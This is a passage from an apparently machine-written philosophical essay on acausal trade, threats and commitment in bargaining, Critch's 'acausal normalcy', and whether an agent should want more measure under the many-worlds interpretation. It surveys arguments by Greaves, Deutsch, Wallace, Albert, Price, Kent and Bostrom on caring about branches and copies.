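3. Step 2 is itself a proof of "☐x → x", so ☐(☐x → x) is true.
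4. By the policies, x is true.

Neither civilisation has to simulate the other, and the proof does not depend on anyone's memories or personal tastes. Each must know that the other has adopted a suitable policy, which they cannot learn from the lemma. But a complicated agent can have a simple policy, which supports the commenter's view that instances could deal with distant agents without simplifying themselves.

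### Being easy to threaten

An agent that is easy to find is also easy for hostile agents to find. If only trade is possible, a distant agent that learns about you can only offer you something or leave you alone. But if it can also do things you hate, it may threaten you instead.

Threats can benefit the party making them under the Nash solution because they change the disagreement point. Suppose A and B are dividing a pie of size 1, and A threatens to harm B by 0.4 if they fail to agree, though doing so would also harm A by 0.1. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−0.1, −0.4). Each party then gains 0.75 over its disagreement payoff, so A gets 0.65 of the pie and B gets 0.35.

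Such a threat is risky for A, because if B refuses, A must either carry it out at a loss or reveal that it was bluffing. Suppose A would gain 10 from a successful threat and lose 4 by carrying out a failed one. If B gives in with probability p, A gains on average when 10p is greater than 4(1 − p), or when p is above about 29 per cent. A may leave B alone if it cannot tell whether p is 20 or 40 per cent. If B becomes easy to model and A sees that B would certainly give in, the threat becomes worth making.

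The usual reply is that an agent can commit to ignoring threats. If A can see that B will never give in, p is zero and A would only lose by making the threat. On this reply, being easy to model protects an agent that has committed, since a commitment deters only those who can see it, but it makes an agent that would give in more vulnerable.

The reply has limits. A could also commit to carrying out its threats whatever B's policy is, and each would then want its own commitment to be the one the other takes as given. A policy of refusal would not deter agents that enjoy causing harm or predict badly. It can also be hard to say what counts as a threat. If A says it will help B only in return for four fifths of the gains, B may regard this as extortion while A regards it as ordinary bargaining. An agent that refused all such offers would miss some good trades.

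Uniformity also makes instances more vulnerable to threats, because a hostile agent that finds a threat that works on one can use it on all of them. If the instances differ, the agent may have to study each one separately, which may not be worth the effort. The joint function has an advantage here, because distant agents can learn from it what the instances will trade for without learning what each one fears. Forgetting would remove some of those fears, but it could also remove the experiences that made an instance refuse to give in.

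### Norms that anyone could work out

Critch thinks discussions of acausal trade focus too much on dealings between two particular agents, especially the worst dealings. He has heard that the subject has harmed some people's mental health, and blames this mainly on how others have presented it. In his view, a civilisation does better to ask what distant civilisations in general would value, because many of them might then reward it. Civilisations could also agree on norms, including refusing certain kinds of trade. He calls this "acausal normalcy", and says moral philosophy is the closest people have come to working out such norms.

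Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, fences and national borders. "You should get my consent before entering my home" seems more fundamental to many people than a rule about following each season's fashions, and a civilisation that knew nothing about humans might think of something like it. On a larger scale, civilisations that followed the norm would get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. Critch doesn't argue for these examples in detail, and it is more plausible that many civilisations would understand such norms than that all of them would obey them. He accepts that people often break such norms and doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and follow them.

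If Critch is right, distant agents can find an agent easy to deal with even if it isn't simple. They could work out the norms without identifying any particular person, and an agent that remembers its complicated past can follow those norms just as well as one that has forgotten it.

Power may still matter. One commenter on Critch's argument wrote that an all-powerful agent that knew its position would probably have no interest in cooperating, while a powerless one would be glad to. The commenter suggested that the norms of more powerful beings should therefore count for more, though slightly less than in proportion to their power. In Chae and Moulin's terms, with power in place of the number of members, α would be a little below 1. An agent with more measure might then have more influence over the norms, provided its measure gave it power over things others cared about.

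## Wanting to exist more for its own sake

A person may want more measure even if it never makes them safer, more influential or better placed to trade. The LessWrong commenter who doubted the other motives thought wanting to "exist more" was a reasonable enough value. Showing that measure brings no such benefits doesn't refute this desire. But one can still ask what exactly the person wants, whether many-worlds theory gives them any reason to want it, and whether they already have it.

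### Existing at all, existing more and existing well

Someone who wants to "exist more" may want to exist at all, to have a larger amount of existence, or to have a good existence. These desires can conflict. Suppose a patient must choose between two treatments. The safer one leaves them alive on all of their present measure, with a quality of life of 6. The riskier one leaves them alive on 60 per cent of it, with a quality of 9. A patient who only wants to exist somewhere has no preference. One who wants as much existence as possible chooses the safer treatment, and one who cares only about how good life is wherever they are alive chooses the riskier one. Mallah's formula multiplies measure by quality, so the safer treatment scores 6 and the riskier one 5.4.

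Under many-worlds theories, the desire to exist at all is too easily satisfied to guide anyone's actions. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) discusses a similar problem about evidence. If a theory implies only that life exists on some branch of tiny measure, the existence of life hardly supports the theory, because it also implies that every other rare event happens on some branch. According to the paper, measure probably doesn't settle every question about evidence, but it is unavoidable when one asks what a typical observer should expect to see.

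Valuing a good life in proportion to its measure is also different from valuing measure itself. If a life has a quality of −5, doubling its measure makes Mallah's total twice as bad. Only someone who values the amount of existence for its own sake would see anything good in the doubling.

### Caring about successors

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the most developed account of why measure should matter to a person. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), Greaves considers Alice, who is about to measure the spin of a particle. One of her successors will see "up" and the other will see "down". Greaves argues, against some defenders of many worlds, that Alice should not feel uncertain about which of them she will become, because uncertainty requires a fact that one doesn't know, and Alice knows all the facts. She will see up and she will see down,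 though no successor will see both.

Alice still has to make decisions that help one successor and harm the other. In Greaves's example, she can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, her spin-down successor gets chocolate and her spin-up successor has to eat olives, which she hates. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Let chocolate be worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If Alice gives 70 per cent of her concern to the spin-down successor, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If she gives that successor only 30 per cent, it is worth −0.4.

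These shares of concern are Alice's caring measure. Greaves argues that a rational person's shares match the squared amplitudes of the branches. If spin-down has 70 per cent of the measure, Alice should care more about that successor because "more of my future lies that way". Greaves thinks there is less of the spin-up successor, but not that she is less real.

Greaves thinks that believers in many worlds need such a rule for two reasons. Without it, they would have no way to weigh their successors' interests against one another. They would also lose their evidence for quantum mechanics, because the theory would predict that every possible series of experimental results occurs on some branch, so observing any particular series would not support it.

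### The argument of Deutsch and Wallace

David Deutsch first tried to explain quantum probabilities by postulating an infinite set of universes and a measure over them. According to *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019), he turned to decision theory because the choice of measure seemed arbitrary. In 1999 he argued that a rational agent must weight branches by squared amplitude. Wallace explains the basic idea in *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an unpublished paper that he keeps online but may no longer endorse.

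Suppose an atom decays on one branch and not on the other. An agent can choose to receive $1,000 either on the branch with the decay or on the branch without it. Before the agent can spend the money, a physical process erases every trace of whether the atom decayed and which option the agent chose. Either way, one successor then has $1,000 and the other has nothing. If the branches have equal amplitudes, the two options lead to the same quantum state, so an agent who only wants to spend the money should be indifferent between them. The agent must therefore care equally about both branches.

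The argument needs another step when the amplitudes are unequal. In the 10/90 neutron experiment, an experimenter can use a second system to produce ten equally weighted branches, one for the first detector and nine for the second. The agent should care equally about the ten branches, so 10 per cent of their concern goes to the first detector and 90 per cent to the second. Deutsch and Wallace then assume that an agent shouldn't care how a measurement is carried out, as long as it measures the same thing and leads to the same rewards. If so, the agent should also divide their concern 10/90 when the experimenter uses the detectors alone.

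Wallace calls this assumption measurement neutrality. It seems obvious in a single world, but Greaves points out that the two methods produce different patterns of branching. An "egalitarian", who cares equally about every successor, would accept 10/90 when there are ten branches but insist on 50/50 when there are two. Greaves rejects egalitarianism because it needs an exact number of branches, and there is no such number.

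This defeats a rule that counts branches, but it doesn't prove measurement neutrality. Greaves thinks the assumption loses most of its justification once we stop treating Alice as uncertain. She therefore accepts caring about branches in proportion to their squared amplitude as a basic principle. Decision theory shows that this principle is coherent, but not that everyone must accept it. She compares it to ordinary self-interest. It isn't contradictory to have no concern for whoever wakes up tomorrow with your memories, but most people don't think they need an argument for caring.

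### Branches where one is fatter

The philosopher David Albert parodied the idea that people should care more about a branch because there is more of them on it. He suggested that, by that reasoning, they might as well care more about the branches where they are fatter.

Suppose a man has two successors, one weighing 100 kg and the other 50 kg, on branches of equal measure. If he cares about them in proportion to their body weight, the heavier one gets two thirds of his concern. He will accept a bet that pays $10 on the heavier successor's branch and costs $15 on the other, because he values it at about $1.67 (⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 15). Someone who cared about both successors equally would value it at −$2.50.

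Wallace replies to such rules by appealing to consistency over time. *Three kinds of branching universe* includes the principle that an agent should be indifferent between two futures if they become identical before anyone can spend the rewards. Suppose both successors weigh 75 kg by the time they can spend their winnings, and no trace of their earlier weights remains. The man still prefers the money to arrive on the branch where he is heavier at first, although this makes no difference to what he will do with it. If he reconsiders the bet after the diet, he will also regret having taken it. Squared amplitude avoids this problem because a branch's measure equals the total measure of all the branches that later descend from it, regardless of how the successors' weights change.

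A more careful follower of Albert's rule could count his successors' weights only at the time they spend the money. If one of them is still heavier then, the two futures haven't become identical by that time, and Wallace's principle no longer applies. Consistency therefore rules out the simplest version of the rule but not every version.

Vaidman relies less on rationality, because he postulates the squared-amplitude rule. *Two times or none?* (2025) names a similar postulate after him, under which the probability of a quantum history equals its measure of existence, meaning its share of the wave function. Supporters of this approach can reply to Albert that the frequencies in laboratory records match squared amplitudes and don't vary with the experimenters' body weight.

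That is a good reason not to use body weight to predict results, but the man can still care about it. Even in a single world, he could value $10 more highly in futures where he was heavier. We would think he had strange tastes, not that he had misjudged the chances. Greaves's theory makes this distinction harder to draw because it replaces probabilities with degrees of caring. Albert's parody therefore shows that the phrase "more of me" doesn't justify the rule without an explanation of why amplitude is the relevant kind of "more".

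### Why should weight matter?

The philosopher Huw Price denies that rationality can require such concern. In *Decisions, Decisions* (2008), he argues that decision theory covers how people should pursue what they care about, but leaves them free to care about anything real. If many worlds exist, people can have preferences about the whole collection of branches, including whether good and bad outcomes are spread fairly among them.

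He compares this to a parent with seven children. The parent can leave $1,000 to each child, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The unequal will leaves six children better off and none worse off, but many people would consider it worse because it is unfair. A believer in many worlds might feel the same about their successors. They might gladly buy a lottery ticket, so that one successor becomes rich while the others lose a trivial sum, but refuse a gamble in which one successor suffers terribly so that the rest can gain a little.

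In Price's main example, a shark bites off his right leg. A clinic offers to grow him a replacement, and he agrees. He then learns that the surgeons will instead copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Price is much less happy with this plan, and learning that the other ward is on a branch of very low weight doesn't reassure him. If the new leg is worth 10 on 99.9 per cent of the measure and the copy's loss is −100 on the remaining 0.1 per cent, the weighted total is 9.99 − 0.1 = 9.89, which strongly favours the operation.

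Price says that in a single world, people can ignore a very unlikely victim because they are nearly certain that the victim won't exist, whereas under many worlds the victim certainly exists. Greaves replied at a conference in 2007 that dividing goods among one's successors differs from dividing them among other people, because all the successors are oneself. Price answers that this makes no difference to decision theory, which works equally well for a dying person choosing for the sake of their children. He also doesn't see why, if somebody is fully real, his concern for them should depend on how much of them exists.

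Price makes a strong case that a rational person could reject the weights, but it is less clear how anyone could live without them. Nearly everything people do hurts somebody on some branch, so a person who gave every injury full consideration could hardly act. Price concedes that his examples fall far short of a general policy for living with many worlds.

In *One world versus many*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2009) argues that the weight may be just a number attached to a branch. He describes simple imaginary universes where branches have weights that play no part in rational choice or in testing theories. Suppose, for example, that the people running a simulated world copy it and label one copy 0.9 and the other 0.1. The inhabitants would have no obvious reason to care nine times as much about the first copy. Kent also objects that Wallace applies an exact decision theory to branches without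 exact boundaries, and that a strategy can break Wallace's rules and still be coherent.

Quantum weights are more than labels, since they have physical effects when branches interfere, but that doesn't show that they deserve anybody's concern.

Papineau responds that one-world theories are no better off, because philosophers have never agreed on why people should act on probabilities either. Price and Kent both reject the comparison. Price considers probability a guide for people who don't know what will happen, so using it that way needs no further justification. Kent suggests that a one-world theory could do without fundamental probabilities by treating the results of all random events as a long string of unknown data. Scientists could still prefer whichever theory described that data most simply.

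Recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) objects that one can't defend a principle of rationality by saying that people who follow it will probably succeed, because "probably" has no meaning until one has derived the probabilities. Some people who were exactly like you until now will break every sensible rule and do well, and calling them rare because they have low measure assumes what the argument has to prove. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) asks, without using decision theory, which weights remain consistent when one divides the records of a measurement more finely. Its answer is squared amplitude, but it makes no claim about how agents should choose. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) still lists the justification of squared amplitude among the theory's main difficulties.

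### Dividing concern without wanting more

Deutsch and Wallace's argument concerns only relative measure, so even if it is right, it gives nobody a reason to want a larger total measure. A parent who cares equally about three children doesn't necessarily want a fourth. Likewise, Alice can give 70 per cent of her concern to one successor without wishing there were more of her in total.

The same is true of theories that use uncertainty instead of concern. As *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* notes, much recent work bases quantum probability on the interval between a measurement and the observer seeing its result. During that interval, Alice has split but doesn't know which successor she is. If she is 70 per cent confident that she is on the spin-down branch, she can use this to judge what to expect, but not whether a larger total would be better.

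Wallace does consider one form of this desire, wanting as many successors as possible. He admits that it doesn't seem at all unreasonable, but gives two objections. First, such a person would have to keep track of countless microscopic events that cause branching, though none has any noticeable effect. Second, they could never finish evaluating a choice, because they would have to work out how much branching it would cause over the entire future of the universe. Wallace compares this to wanting to date somebody with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nobody could do anything to bring that about, so in practice the person would have to choose partners on other grounds, and those grounds would arguably be their real desires.

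These objections don't apply to a desire for more measure, because splitting doesn't change the total. A person who wants measure can ignore the vast majority of branching events, as Wallace thinks everybody should. But for the same reason, they can only avoid losing measure, which in practice mostly means staying alive.

### Whether a second copy adds anything

Copying might get around this limit, if it counts as existing more. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first answer "Duplication" and the second "Unification". He leaves open whether there would be one person or two, because he thinks one person might have two identical experiences at the same time.

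Bostrom argues against Unification on ethical grounds. If it is true, copying a brain that is in agony creates no additional pain, so nobody could object to the copying on the ground that it adds pain. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already. Unification would then imply, absurdly in Bostrom's view, that nobody can add to the pain or pleasure in the universe, because all the possible experiences exist whatever we do.

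His other main argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 because of a fault or an illusion. If the real temperature is 2.7, far more observers will measure 2.7 than 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence for that temperature. But if identical experiences count only once, this difference disappears, because each possible experience of either reading occurs exactly once.

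Bruno (2008), replying on a mailing list, called Bostrom's ethical argument "wishful thinking", since an unwelcome consequence doesn't make a view false. He suggested that ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are more common than others. His objection weakens the argument as proof, but his solution works only if the frequency of experiences matters.

Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires. Inserting an insulating sheet along the middle of each wire, and through every other part of the machine, turns it into two computers that could respond to different inputs, while drawing an imaginary line in the same place changes nothing. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, even though all the copper was there before. He also argues that if the insulation randomly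 lets some signals through, there can be a fraction of an additional experience.

If this is right, a machine with wires twice as thick doesn't have twice as much experience, because added size makes no difference until the parts can work independently. Presumably a fatter person doesn't have more experience either. But the result doesn't give similar support to squared amplitude, because the experience in Bostrom's example depends on whether the parts are independent, not on quantum weight.

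Duplication also doesn't imply that a person should want to be copied. The remark in the LessWrong discussion that no coherence theorem requires an agent to add up its copies applies here too. A coherence theorem shows that an agent whose preferences violate certain conditions, such as consistency between choices, will sometimes choose badly by its own standards. Such theorems constrain how the agent combines the values of uncertain outcomes, but they don't determine how much each outcome is worth.

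Suppose an agent has to choose between having one copy of itself for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of three copies and a 50% chance of none. If the agent values each copy at 1, the gamble is worth 1.5, so the agent takes it. If the agent values having at least one copy at 1 and additional copies at 0, the gamble is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses the certain copy. Both agents are coherent, and the second can accept that three copies have three times as much experience while regarding the extra experience as no benefit to itself.

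### The argument from quantum amplitude

Some people believe that identical minds matter only once, a view that *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* calls "Ignore-Copies". The reason it gives for this view is that the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined, and so cannot matter. It then explores a tension between the view and the many-worlds interpretation.

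The tension resembles Bostrom's problem with an infinite universe. If many worlds exist, nearly every possible state of mind occurs on some branch. Suppose a government adopts a policy that causes a certain kind of suffering on 99 per cent of the measure instead of 1 per cent. If repeating an experience adds nothing, and the same experiences already occur within the 1 per cent, the policy does no additional harm. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must accept that the amount of an experience matters, and may then find it harder to say that a second copy in the next room adds nothing. *The quantum amplitude argument against ethics deduplication* accepts this conclusion and holds that running the same conscious computation twice produces more morally relevant experience.

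One critic objected that physics doesn't determine what has value or show how measure is related to consciousness. If people on a branch with 1 per cent of the measure suffer as intensely as anyone else, the critic argued, their misery is as bad as the same misery occurring with certainty. Ethics would work in the same way as probability if their suffering were fainter, but that isn't evidence that it is. Our own world must also have a measure below 1, yet it feels fully real to us. The critic added that wrong predictions eventually conflict with observations, whereas nobody can check a moral weighting by experiencing another person's pain.

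This is a good objection to the idea that low-measure experiences are faint. But someone can believe that an experience is fully intense and that there is less of it. One person's headache can hurt as much as each of ten people's headaches, but there is less pain overall. In Deutsch's early theory, this is literally true of measure, because each branch consists of many identical worlds and a branch with less measure has fewer people in it. The critic agreed that this would justify the discount. Without those additional worlds, it is an open question whether measure is at all like a number of people.

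A person could also reject counting copies because their number is unclear, but still weight experiences by squared amplitude, which has an exact value for any definite branch. This position avoids the worst consequences of the Ignore-Copies view without implying that a second computer adds anything or giving an agent a reason to copy itself.

### People who are almost you

The commenter who allowed that wanting to exist more was reasonable also thought that people can mostly satisfy the wish without doing anything. A great many branches contain people who share one's decision-making methods and 99.99 per cent of one's personality. If these people count as oneself, one already exists far more than one might have supposed.

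This works well for a person who values others in proportion to their similarity. Suppose someone's exact copies have a measure of 0.001 and their near-copies have a measure of 0.1. If each near-copy counts as 0.9999 of an exact copy, the total is 0.001 + 0.09999 = 0.10099. Turning every near-copy into an exact copy would add only 0.00001. Another participant in the discussion described weighting other agents in a similar way, by how closely their behaviour matched the participant's own.

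It isn't clear, however, what 99.99 per cent of a personality means. A near-copy might share almost all of a woman's habits and opinions but have no memory of her daughter. The woman might feel that this small difference matters more than everything they have in common. For her, the commenter's estimate depends on which details are missing, not how many.

According to Wallace, the philosopher Adam Elga suggested that a person might reasonably want variety among their successors. Someone who slightly prefers being a physicist to being a musician might most want to be a physicist on some branches and a musician on others. Wallace doesn't share this intuition, and thinks such preferences rarely affect ordinary decisions. But a person who has them would gain little from thousands of near-identical physicists, and might be pleased to have fewer instances if those instances led more varied lives.

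The commenter's answer fails for anyone who cares only about a single continuous life. One participant asked what acausal trade could offer somebody who wants only "this one specific instance of myself" to survive and flourish, connected to all its earlier stages by an unbroken chain. Such a person has no use for near-copies on other branches, and wouldn't regard even a perfect duplicate as part of their life unless it descended from them in the right way.

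For the same reason, they have nothing to gain from most ways of increasing measure. Forgetting a detail might make them match more people elsewhere, but those people still wouldn't belong to the chain. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the chain splits whenever they do, so they have to decide whether every successor continues it. Greaves would say they all do, because each has the connections to the original person that ordinary survival involves. The person then has a reason to protect all of their successors, and might reasonably care most about those with the most measure. But splitting doesn't increase their total measure, so their wish to exist more is only a wish to go on living.
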